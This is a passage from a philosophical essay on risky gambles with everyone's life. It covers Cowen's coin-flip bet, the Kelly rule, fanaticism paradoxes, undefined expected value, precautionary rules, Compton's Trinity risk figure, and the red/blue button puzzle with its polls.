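Cowen's gamble is only just favourable, because its 49% risk is barely below the 50% threshold for accepting a chance to double the world's value. Small changes to the values can therefore reverse the decision. At these odds, the second Earth has to add at least 96% as much value as the first. Bankman-Fried specified that the two Earths must not share a universe, because our descendants might have colonised the other planet anyway. A chooser for whom each additional Earth adds less value should refuse if γ is above about 0.03. Someone with a person-affecting view should also refuse, because the second Earth does nothing for people who already exist.

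Cowen could answer most of these replies by improving the prize. If the chooser's utility is the square root of the number of Earths, offering four Earths instead of two brings the expected utility back to 0.51 × √4 = 1.02. Cowen could offer the person-affecting chooser a doubling of the value of everybody's remaining life instead of an extra planet.

*flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends taking the bet and discusses what it would mean to double everything one values. Doubling the number of Earths might not double their value. But if the offer is to double value by the chooser's own measure, that measure already includes any loss of value from repetition, so the chooser can't cite that loss as a reason to refuse. The chooser can still deny that such a prize is possible. If value has an upper limit and the world already contains more than half of that amount,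 the world's value can't be doubled.

### The Kelly rule

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private but unreliable wire while he can still bet at even money. Each report is right with probability *q*. Staking everything on every bet maximises his expected capital, which after *N* bets is (2*q*)^*N* times what he started with. But if he never stops, he goes broke with probability one. When *q* = 0.51, this strategy has the same odds and payoffs as Cowen's game, but with money at stake.

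Suppose he stakes only a fraction *f* of his capital each time. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so over a long series it grows at a rate per bet of

*q* × log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) × log(1 − *f*).

This rate is highest when *f* = 2*q* − 1, which is 2% for a 51% chance of winning. The table compares several stakes over 1,000 bets. The typical result assumes 510 wins and 490 losses.

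| Stake | Typical multiple of starting capital | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 4% | 1.00 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 0 | about 400 million |

Above 4%, higher stakes raise the average result, but the typical gambler loses money because a few very lucky series account for almost all of the average. But with a 99% chance of winning, the rule recommends staking 98% of everything, and Ziemba (2016) counts such extremely large bets among its bad properties.

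Constantin writes in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that the leaders of FTX believed in betting more than the Kelly rule recommends and in accepting an endless series of double-or-nothing bets. The rule does not tell us to refuse a single round of Cowen's gamble, though it seems an obvious answer to them. Kelly says he uses logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, and not because of how much the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings. If the game ended after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how he compared being broke with having a fortune.

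The rule also requires a stake that the gambler can divide. A civilisation with fifty Earths could follow it by staking one, but with only one Earth, the possible stakes are nothing and everything. Under the formula, the gambler should never stake everything unless winning is certain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This makes losing infinitely bad, which causes the problems described earlier.

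### Putting a ceiling on utility

If utility has a ceiling, the series of bets eventually stops. Once the world's utility is more than 51% of the ceiling, no prize is large enough to justify a 49% risk of losing everything.

But a chooser whose utility has a ceiling may still stop very late. Suppose the utility of *n* Earths is 1 − e^(−*n*/1000), so the ceiling is about a thousand times the utility of one Earth. This chooser should keep playing until there are 64 Earths. That takes six wins in a row, so they have a 98% chance of losing everything first. As in Jones's model, only a low ceiling would make them cautious from the start.

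### Immortality or instant death

A single gamble can raise a similar problem if the prize is large enough. The economist Bryan Caplan (2018) imagines tossing a fair coin that brings healthy immortality on heads and instant death on tails. A half chance of living forever still gives an infinite expected number of years, which seems to favour tossing the coin. Yet Caplan suspects that almost nobody would do it, and he shudders at the idea himself.

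Discounting makes the prize's value finite. At 3% a year, an endless life is worth about 33 years today, so an even chance of one is worth about 17, the same as 23 certain years. People should therefore toss the coin only if they expect to live less than 23 more years. One of Caplan's readers, David Henderson, would wait until he was 90, or perhaps 85. Waiting makes sense if the offer stays open, because he would then risk only his last few years for the same prize.

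Without discounting or a ceiling on value, tossing the coin today and tossing it at 90 both have infinite expected value, so comparing their expected values can't show why waiting is better. A gamble with only a one-in-a-billion chance of immortality also has infinite expected value.

### The devil's tickets

The same problem can arise from finite prizes and tiny risks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

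Each of these offers is much better than Cowen's because it multiplies the expected years of life by almost ten, at an extra risk of only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, however, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of being valid, and dies that night.

Mild curvature doesn't prevent this. With a power curve, every trade is favourable for any γ below about 0.9995. If instead each tenfold increase in the length of life adds as much utility as the first year, the person stops after about a thousand trades, with a 37% chance of holding a valid ticket. But the devil can start again by offering much larger multiples. Buchak's rule doesn't stop the devil either, because it gives every probability above zero a fixed weight, and a large enough prize can make up for a small weight.

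Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of these features:

- *Timidity.* Sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Recklessness.* For any sure prize and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure prize.
- *Non-transitivity.* A can be better than B and B better than C although A is not better than C.

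The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability. A finite number of such steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

### The costs of timidity

Under expected value theory, timidity is equivalent to an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such a limit exists even for extra years of one's own life, and they think it less plausible for other goods. In Francis's moral version, in *Summary*, each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the last, so anyone who stops trading lets vast numbers of people die for the sake of a 0.1% difference in probability.

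Beckstead and Thomas also describe a machine that saves 1,000 lives if a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance wins. When the ticket wins, a new design saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. The new design seems clearly better. The next design saves 100,000 lives in the same 99% of winning cases and 998 in the rest. After a thousand improvements, the machine saves 10^1003 lives with probability 9.9% and nobody otherwise. Anyone who rates the last machine no better than the first must reject at least one of the improvements, although each one saves ten times as many lives in 99% of winning cases and only one fewer in the rest.

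Timidity also makes choices depend on distant events. Suppose one plan saves *n* people with probability *p* + *q*, and another saves a much larger number, *n* + *N*, with the slightly smaller probability *p*. For some such numbers, the timid chooser does not prefer the second plan. Now suppose that, with probability *p*, somebody in a distant galaxy will save *n* people whatever we do. The totals can then be the same as before if our first plan saves *n* people here with the tiny probability *q*, and our second saves *N* people with the much larger probability *p*. The second plan is obviously better, but a timid chooser who looks at the totals still does not prefer it.

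A theory that puts a ceiling on utility can still favor long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, historians in a utopia believe that past generations also lived extremely well, but cannot exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits hardly count. A policy that helps a few people only if there was a conspiracy may therefore rank above one that helps everyone if there was none.

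Some philosophers avoid recklessness by ignoring very improbable outcomes. But we can divide outcomes as finely as we like. An even chance of ten happy years is also a small chance of each of the many ways those years could go, and if every one of those chances falls below the threshold, we would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ignores the best and worst tails of the distribution except to break ties. But with a threshold of one in 100,000, it still favors giving up any sure prize for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough one. It also implies that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a trivially higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one.

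### The costs of recklessness and of giving up transitivity

A reckless chooser gives up a sure century of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough one. Many philosophers call this fanaticism. Russell's definition in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also includes the claim that a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster can be worse than any given bad outcome.

Our reactions to these cases may be unreliable, because nobody can imagine 10^50,000 years, and in real life anyone who promised them would probably be lying. But recklessness also has a more formal problem. If the St Petersburg game pays in years of life, a reckless chooser who maximises expected years prefers playing it to any number of years for certain, and so to every prize that the game can pay. After playing once, this person would exchange whatever they won for another play. They know this before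 they start, even though the second game is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that a game of this kind exists for every reckless theory, unless the theory allows a gamble to do at least as well as another in every possible case without being at least as good.

The reckless should also give up any finite good for any chance of immortality above zero. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a certain century of life, the same chance of living forever must be better still. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that expected value works well only while the numbers are finite, and called infinity "a relevant unknown".

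Dropping transitivity would let us accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But if the devil offered all 50,001 tickets at once, none would be best, because each would be worse than some other ticket. Someone who followed this ranking one trade at a time could also pay a small fee for every trade, including a final swap of the last ticket for the first, and end up with the ticket they started with and less money.

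Beckstead and Thomas do not say which unwelcome implication we should accept. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be defended in full generality. A ceiling on value seems easiest to accept for one's own lifespan, since nobody knows what the billionth century of life would add. It is much harder to accept for other people's lives, because the billionth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

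### When the expected value does not exist

Every finite series of gambles discussed so far has had an expected value, even if following it led to ruin. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that humanity's future may have no expected value. He challenges the view that lives count equally whenever they occur, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all lives, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

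The Pasadena game shows how an expected value can fail to exist. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss *n*, the player receives 2^*n*/*n* when *n* is odd and loses that amount when *n* is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If we add the terms in this order, their sum approaches about 0.69. If we take two losses after each gain, it approaches about 0.35, and other orders can give any total we like. Since nothing about the game makes one order correct, it has no expected value. Wilkinson points out that any gamble with even a small chance of leading to a Pasadena game has the same problem.

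His argument doesn't rely on anyone playing the gamble. In his model of the distant future, life spreads to clusters so far apart that the expansion of space prevents a disaster in one from reaching another. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and is at least as likely to found one as to die out. The probability distribution for the total amount of life then has a very long tail, in which quadrupling the total only about halves the chance of exceeding it. Each fourfold increase in size therefore adds more to the expected value than the last. If the average life might be either good or bad, the good futures contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones minus infinity, and the two have no defined sum.

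In this model, the total is certain to be finite but has no finite average only if clusters multiply and die out at equal rates. If they die out faster, the expected total is finite. If they multiply faster, life may never end, which brings in the infinite outcomes that Wilkinson wants to set aside. Uncertainty about the rates makes his conclusion easier to reach, because the expected total grows without limit as the two rates get closer. Someone who thinks that every small gap between them is possible can end up without an expected value even if the rates are never exactly equal.

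The consequences would be absurd. Expected value theory could not rank saving a child above doing nothing, or even rank two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future as equally good. It could not rank a higher chance of human survival against a lower one, so it could not rank the options in Cowen's gamble either.

Curved utility can solve the problem if it shrinks extreme gains and losses enough, which in this model requires a curve that bends more than the square root. Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and change how we take the average. His method, Invariant Value Theory, has three steps:

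1. Arrange each option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Leave out an equally probable slice at each end and calculate the expected value of the rest.
3. Make the slices smaller and smaller, and see what number the result approaches.

A future whose good and bad possibilities mirror each other gets a value of zero, because the possibilities cancel at every step. To compare two options, we can match outcomes at the same position in each list and apply the method to the differences. If saving the child adds the same amount to every outcome, that option comes out better by that amount. Where ordinary expected values exist, the method gives the same values.

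One drawback of the method is that, like Buchak's rule, it violates the independence axiom. Leaving out equal slices from each end may also seem arbitrary, since cutting one end twice as fast could give a different answer. Wilkinson replies that only equal slices give every symmetric gamble the value at its centre.

The method also brings back a strong form of recklessness. If the distant future is even slightly more likely to be good than bad in his model, even the smallest increase in the chance of reaching it is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. If good and bad are equally likely, the increase is worth nothing, and if bad is slightly more likely, it is worse than any finite loss. The value of preventing extinction would depend entirely on whether the probability of a good future is above, at or below one half, and nobody can estimate that probability so precisely.

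## Should some gambles be refused whatever their expected value?

Some philosophers have proposed rules that forbid certain gambles with everyone's life and don't require anyone to calculate an expected value. Such rules would be useful if Wilkinson is right that the expected value of humanity's future is undefined, or if the probabilities are mostly guesswork.

### Jonas's ban

The German philosopher Hans Jonas held that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). He thought that our power to change ourselves and our surroundings was growing while our ability to foresee the results was shrinking. Decisions that look small become part of a common practice, and their effects build up in ways that past experience doesn't help us predict. Because it includes "essence", the ban covers not only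 extinction but also futures in which people survive but lose whatever makes them human.

Jonas also proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics object that this discounts evidence on one side only, which could distort our beliefs and do more harm than good. Defenders answer that regulators aim to prevent harm, while scientists aim to find the truth, so regulators can use a different standard of evidence and act on a warning without believing it.

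If the ban covers every chance of extinction, however small, it forbids everything. A government that tries to deflect an asteroid might cause a fatal accident, but the asteroid might hit if the government does nothing.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists several authors who hold that absolute moral rules can still guide us under risk if we ignore sufficiently small chances of breaking them. Ignoring those chances turns an absolute ban into a limit on risk, which has its own problems.

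Another option is to forbid only gambles for gain. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel and other philosophers who call certain moral rules absolute still allow that preventing a catastrophe might require exceptions. Kavka lets consequences override other moral considerations only when an enormous harm is at stake and people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise. He finds it much harder to justify doing one person a serious injustice to provide positive benefits to others.

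If we read Jonas's ban in a similar way, we may risk humanity to save it but not to enrich it. We could then accept a 0.2% chance of killing everyone to deflect an asteroid that has a 5% chance of doing so, but not to make the economy grow faster. But many gambles fit either description. A much longer life is a gain compared with a normal lifespan, though Bostrom uses a comparison with surgery to present it as a cure for a fatal disease.

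### Maximin

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it needs just a ranking of the outcomes. For someone who ranks "all die" last, it selects the opposed coins, because they never kill everyone. It ranks the shared coin and the separate coins equally, since either might kill everyone. Lexical priority at least favors the option with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. Maximin ignores that chance, so if every option might end in extinction, it treats risks of one in a billion and 99% as equally good.

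Maximin can also be far too cautious when nothing terrible is at stake. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second has only a 1% chance of yielding 5.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that we use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

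1. We cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or our estimates are extremely insecure.
2. We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes we consider are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks disputes about climate change are really about whether the conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable.

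Earlier work on climate change by Gardiner (2004) gives reasons to think that the first condition often holds. Society will change unpredictably over the periods that matter, and the results of economic models can depend heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 5% a year, losing all the real estate in Denmark, worth about $238 billion, in 500 years is equivalent to losing $6 today.

Chanel and Chichilnisky's billion-pill gamble fails the first condition, that the probabilities are unknown, because its odds are known exactly. Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction probably meets it, because his risk figures are guesses. The second condition is that the chooser cares little about further gains. Whether Jones's trade-off meets it depends on who is choosing, since extra consumption matters less to an average American than to somebody poor. The longer lives in Bostrom's gamble would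 matter enormously to somebody with a year left to live, who may also deny that refusing guarantees an acceptable minimum. A shared gamble needs a single decision for everyone, but these conditions can hold for some people and not others.

The fourth condition may seem to conflict with the first, because we have to judge which outcomes are realistic without knowing how likely they are. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility on scientific grounds, such as whether it has a precedent or fits with what we already know. This rules out pure fantasy but leaves borderline cases, and under maximin a single borderline case can determine which option we should choose.

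Critics also doubt that Gardiner has found what cautious people have in common. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) claims that his principle does not match our intuitions about the central cases, and that a few practices from navigation match them better.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two ways to defend giving special attention to the worst case. One is to give worse outcomes extra weight, as Buchak's rule does. The other is to decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable whenever we can't assign precise ones. If the chance that a gamble kills everyone is between 1% and 10%, we treat it as 10%. This second rule is much less strict than maximin, since it still allows the gamble if the acceptance threshold is 50%. It coincides with maximin only when the range extends to 100%.

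Minimax regret, a rival rule that also ignores probabilities, compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the best alternative. Its supporters like it because it counts the benefits we give up by being careful. For gambles of this kind, it gives the same advice as expected utility with a 50% chance of disaster. In Bostrom's simplest case, each person could lose 1,360 years of life if we refuse and 40 if we accept, so minimax regret recommends launching whatever the risk. If we add a trillion future lives that don't depend on the launch, we could lose about 11 trillion life-years by refusing and about 70 trillion by accepting, so it recommends refusing. Being unable to estimate probabilities therefore doesn't justify caution by itself.

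### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

People who can't put numbers on two dangers may still know which is more likely. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson notes that the rational response to a catastrophic risk arguably depends on whether we can put numbers on the probabilities, can only compare them, or can do neither. In 1980, Kavka proposed a principle for people who can only compare how likely the possible disasters are and how bad they would be. When every option carries some risk of disaster, he says, they should choose the one with the lowest chance of *any* disaster.

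He applied his principle to the Cold War. He thought unilateral disarmament was more likely to lead to Soviet domination than nuclear deterrence was to lead to nuclear war, though nuclear war would be the worse disaster. His principle therefore favoured deterrence.

McMahan objects that the comparison leaves out two of the four risks: war after disarmament and domination under deterrence. The table gives two sets of invented estimates that rank all four risks in the same order.

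| | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (first estimates) | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Disarmament (first estimates) | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Deterrence (second estimates) | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| Disarmament (second estimates) | 1% | 10% | 11% |

Deterrence has the lower chance of disaster in the first set and the higher chance in the second, so a chooser who knows only the order can't apply the principle. The order would be enough if war after disarmament were at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan thinks it plausible that war after disarmament is less likely, because the Soviets would have little reason to launch a large attack on a disarmed country, and because supporters of deterrence had themselves warned that the Soviets might coerce the United States despite its weapons.

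Kavka's principle also treats all disasters alike. If one option has a 2% chance of killing everyone and another has a 3% chance of killing only the chooser, and both outcomes count as disasters, a chooser following the principle would take the first. Kavka could answer that his principle isn't needed here, since we can measure how much worse the first disaster is. But then the principle applies only when we know very little about the stakes. He concedes that if deterrence were likely to lead to nuclear war, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope" and limiting the disaster's size would matter more.

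McMahan's own rule is to reduce the chance of the worse disaster, provided that this does not raise the chance of the lesser one by significantly more. In the first set of estimates, disarming cuts the risk of war by 4.5 percentage points and raises the risk of domination by 9. To decide whether that increase is too large, we need to know whether war would be more than twice as bad as domination. McMahan accepts that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the increase in the other risk we should tolerate, so applying his rule means comparing expected losses, even without explicit numbers.

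### Three in a million

A ceiling forbids any act whose chance of killing everyone is above a fixed limit. The most famous such limit comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists considered whether an explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction and burn the air and the sea. In the version given by Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Arthur Compton decided the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance of this below three in a million.

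The figure comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck for *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the first test. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives a different account of the interview, in which Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million. That is about a ninth of the other number, and it is an estimate of the risk rather than a limit on it. In *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan writes more cautiously that Compton "allegedly" said this.

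The physicist Hans Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite. His only worry was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. He had sounded a little less certain before a Senate committee, calling ignition "extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine. The story is therefore weak evidence that anyone applied a ceiling in 1945.

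Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, this is Jonas's ban, which a risk of three in a million would break. Germany had surrendered two months before the July 1945 test, so the test could no longer save anybody from the Nazis. A fixed ceiling on risk doesn't reflect this, because it stays the same however much an act achieves. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million meant about 6,900 expected deaths, and a risk of one in three million meant about 770.

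A fixed ceiling can also forbid every option. If the limit is 0.1%, it rules out both deflecting the asteroid, which carries a 0.2% risk, and leaving it alone, which carries a 5% risk. Defenders can avoid this by limiting only the risk that an act adds compared with doing nothing. Deflecting the asteroid lowers the total risk, so it would be allowed.

### How to count the acts

A hundred acts that each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone all pass a ceiling of 0.1%. Together, however, they carry a risk of

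1 − 0.9999^100,

or about 1%. Someone whose plan carries a 1% risk could therefore divide it into a hundred parts and get each part approved separately.

The natural reply is to put the ceiling on the total risk. A ceiling of 0.1% then leaves room for ten such acts, and somebody has to decide who may perform them. Once humanity has survived all ten, the eleventh act is exactly as dangerous as the first was, so it seems odd to allow one and forbid the other. A defender can say that the ceiling applies to the whole plan. If people started counting again from zero after surviving each set of ten acts, the ceiling would not limit the total, and a hundred acts would carry the same 1% risk as before.

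The total risk also depends on the period it covers. A steady risk of one in a million a year reaches a limit of 0.1% in about a thousand years. To stay within that limit for Parfit's billion years, we would have to keep the average risk down to about one in a trillion a year. We could stay within it for all time only if the risks kept shrinking, for example by starting at 0.05% in the first year and halving every year after that. A limit on the risk per year is easier to apply, and splitting a plan into parts that all happen in the same year doesn't get around it. But a permanent risk of one in a million a year still makes extinction almost certain within ten million years.

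### One's own life and other people's

Most people think that climbing a dangerous face alone is the climber's own decision, even if it may be foolish. This permission may not extend to a group whose members could all die together. McMahan considers the argument that, since each of us should be willing to risk death to defend our country, we should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction to defend it. He replies that people may be willing to risk their own lives only on the assumption that others will survive.

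This attitude is consistent. The chooser in the earlier table who wants someone to carry on values "all live" at 100, "only the chooser dies" at 70 and "all die" at 0. If surrender is worth 95, this person will fight at a 10% risk that only they die, because that gamble is worth 97. They will surrender if the 10% risk is that everyone dies, because fighting is then worth 90.

McMahan adds an argument from liberty. Some people said they would rather die than live under Soviet rule. If the Soviets took over, those people could still choose death, but a nuclear war would give no choice to people who would rather live. The argument is weaker for gambles that offer a benefit, because people who want the benefit can't get it on their own if everyone else refuses.

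Another possible view is that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them. Gardiner reports that the philosopher Henry Shue applies a "No Harm Principle" and a right to physical security to climate change, and finds a real moral problem in exposing future generations to a risk of severe harm, even when nobody is certain what the harm will be. But a right against every imposed risk would forbid driving, since each trip slightly endangers pedestrians. Defenders can allow risks below some limit, but then they face the problem of counting acts again. Or they can allow risks that people impose on one another for their mutual benefit. That would permit driving, since drivers are also pedestrians and nearly everyone gains from roads, but not a gamble with everyone's life whose prize goes mostly to the gambler.

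Respecting such a right may also leave its holders in more danger. Kavka compares a threat to retaliate against a whole country with a policy of striking only targets far from cities. The restricted policy avoids targeting the enemy's civilians, but if it deters less well, war becomes more likely, and fallout or escalation might kill them anyway. Suppose the unrestricted threat leaves a 1% chance of a war that would kill 90% of them, while the restricted policy leaves a 4% chance of a war that would kill 30%. Each civilian's risk of death is then 0.9% under the unrestricted threat and 1.2% under the restricted policy. A civilian who cares only about survival should prefer the unrestricted threat, though they could still resent being used as a hostage.

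### Consent, and what each person could accept

Consent would remove much of the objection to imposed risk, but nobody can get it from everyone. Even if only one person in a billion would refuse a gamble, we should expect about eight refusals in a population of 8 billion. Young children and people who don't exist yet can't consent.

Contractualists, who ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, can replace actual consent with a test of what each person could accept beforehand. The earlier gamble either adds 20 years to every life or kills everyone. If the risk of death is 30%, accepting the gamble raises the remaining life expectancy of someone with five years left by 12.5 years, to 17.5, but lowers that of a child with 75 years left by 8.5 years, to 66.5.

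If any expected loss gives a person a veto, the child can block the gamble. If we go by the larger complaint, the gamble should go ahead, because the older person's complaint is larger. The complaints are equal at a risk of one in three, and above that the child's is larger. A contractualist might also give the child's complaint extra weight because the child has had so little life, which would bring the highest acceptable risk below one in three.

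The test is much stricter if we judge complaints by what actually happens. A child who dies loses 75 years, while nobody loses more than 20 years if the gamble is refused, so the child could reject the gamble however small the risk. But the same reasoning would rule out a vaccine that spares millions of children a week of illness and kills one of them. This is a good reason to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand, at least for ordinary risks.

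For extinction, however, that test has a large gap. As Finneron-Burns argues, people who never exist can't object to anything, so the test leaves out the future that would be lost. A gamble could be acceptable to every living person and still be terrible on the impersonal total view. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a gamble is a good idea, though failing it can show that the gamble wrongs someone now alive.

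### Deaths from refusing

A supporter of Bostrom's gamble can reply to Häggström's complaint about consent that refusing the gamble also leaves people to die without their consent. Roughly 60 million people die every year, and nobody asked those whom the gamble might have saved whether they wanted to wait.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats lack of consent as a veto, because each choice would have some objectors, and vetoing both would leave no options. But it doesn't show that the two choices are equally objectionable. Someone who launches a fatal gamble kills people, while someone who declines to launch it lets them die of existing causes. Many people think killing needs a stronger justification than letting die, though strict consequentialists will disagree.

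The reply also conflates two requests a dying person might make. A patient may have a strong claim to a risky operation on their own body, but they have a much weaker claim to one that would kill everyone else in the hospital if it failed, even if some of the other patients would benefit from its success and would like to try it.

Refusing a gamble for now usually leaves the survivors free to accept it later, when the risk may be lower, but a gamble that has killed everyone can't be undone. For people who die during the delay, however, waiting has the same effect as refusing permanently.

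## What changes when other people's choices help decide who dies?

Most of the gambles so far had fixed probabilities, like a coin toss. But the danger of relying on nuclear deterrence, for example, depends partly on what the other side does. In such cases the chooser has to predict what other people will do before assigning probabilities to the outcomes, and those people may be trying to predict the chooser.

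### The red and blue buttons

In April 2026, the writer Tim Urban posted a puzzle on X that soon spread to other sites. Everyone in the world has to press a red or a blue button in private. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

Someone who cares only about their own survival should press red, which is always safe. Soave (2026), in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, adds that if everybody presses red, everybody lives, so pressing red serves both self-interest and the common good. A commenter quoted in The Tab's *The Red Button vs Blue Button dilemma is causing chaos on TikTok* (2026) replies that it's easier to get half of all people to press blue than to get all of them to press red.

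Both are right about the best cases, but the results in between are very uneven. In a world of 8 billion people, 800 million die if 10% press blue, 3.2 billion die if 40% do, and nobody dies if 51% do. A campaign for blue therefore kills people unless it gets the total past halfway. (The outcome "all die" can't happen, because people who press red always live and everyone lives if everyone presses blue.)

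To see whether one person should press blue, suppose there are *N* others, where *N* is even so that there are no ties. The chooser's press has three possible effects:

- If exactly *N*/2 of the others press blue, a blue press creates a majority and saves those *N*/2 people.
- If fewer than *N*/2 do, a blue press kills the chooser and saves nobody.
- If more than *N*/2 do, everyone lives whatever the chooser presses.

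Now suppose the chooser has no idea what the others will do, and treats every number of blue presses from 0 to *N* as equally likely. Each number then has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). One of them makes the chooser decisive, and *N*/2 of them (from 0 to *N*/2 − 1) make a blue press fatal. On average, pressing blue saves

*N*/2 × 1/(*N* + 1)

other people, and it costs the chooser's life with probability

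(*N*/2)/(*N* + 1).

With ten others, pressing blue has a 1/11 chance of saving five people and a 5/11 chance of killing the chooser, so on average it saves as many lives as it loses. Someone who values a stranger's life exactly as much as their own should therefore be indifferent, and anyone who values their own life more should press red.

Soave argues that one vote among 8 billion is so unlikely to tip the result that you would have to be crazy to press blue. But a decisive blue vote would save about 4 billion lives, so under these assumptions each blue vote saves half a life on average. His argument needs a further premise, for example that we may ignore very small probabilities or that the vote will not be close.

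The table assumes that the population is large and that every share of blue presses within the stated range is equally likely. Other beliefs about that share can make either choice better.

| Share of others who press blue | Others saved, on average | Chooser's risk of death | Press blue if your own life counts for less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 0.5 | 50% | 1 stranger's life |
| 25–75% | 1 | 50% | 2 strangers' lives |
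| 25–55% | 1.7 | 83% | 2 strangers' lives |
| 45–75% | 1.7 | 17% | 10 strangers' lives |
| 20–40% | 0 | 100% | never |
| 60–80% | 0 | 0% | either button will do |

A narrow range that includes 50% favours blue because it makes a near-tie more likely. But a chooser who is sure which side will win can't expect to save anyone by pressing blue, and if they are sure that blue will lose, they should also expect pressing it to kill them.

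The calculation also assumes that every life saved counts equally. A red presser quoted in The Tab objects that pressing blue saves only people who chose blue, since the others were never in danger. Bovens thinks base-jumpers have a weaker claim to protection because they knowingly take a risk, and anyone who thinks the same of blue pressers may count their lives for less.

However, some people who press blue won't understand the question. According to Pirate Wires' *which button would you press*, Urban clarified that even toddlers must choose, alone and without help. Suppose 400 million of the 8 billion are too young to understand and press at random. About 200 million of them will press blue, so Soave's result, in which everybody presses red, can't happen. If the chooser counts only those children among the people they could save, and treats every number of blue presses among the other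 7.6 billion as equally likely, pressing blue saves 0.026 children on average and carries a 50% risk of death. To justify pressing blue, the chooser would have to value a child's life about 19 times as much as their own. Much of the case for blue therefore depends on whether we also want to save the adults who pressed blue to protect the children or each other.

### What the polls found

Blue has won every large poll of this kind described here. The online results in the table come from Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question*, and the survey results come from YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026).

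| Poll | Answers | Blue (or yellow) | Red (or purple) | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, April 2023 | about 3,700 | 70% | 30% | – |
| X, August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| Tim Urban on X, April 2026 | over 95,500 | 57.9% | 42.1% | – |
| YouGov, May 2026, blue and red | 562 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| YouGov, May 2026, yellow and purple | 550 | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The YouTuber MrBeast repeated Urban's question almost word for word on 28 April 2026, and Soave reports that blue won there too. The 2023 poll on X used pills instead of buttons and put only the people who answered it at risk, so no toddlers were in danger and anyone could stay safe by not answering. Blue still did better than in Urban's version. Concern for people who can't understand the question is therefore unlikely to fully explain why people choose blue, though the two polls also reached different audiences.

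The online polls counted whoever saw them and chose to vote. YouGov weighted its sample of 1,112 adult US citizens to match the population, and asked half of them about yellow and purple buttons instead of blue and red ones, in case people were reacting to the colours. The change made little difference overall. Support for the risky button was 14 points higher among Republicans when it was yellow rather than blue (63% against 49%), but 14 points lower among independents. Some Republicans may have chosen red because it is their party's colour, but each of these groups had only about 150 to 210 people, so chance may explain much of the difference in both.

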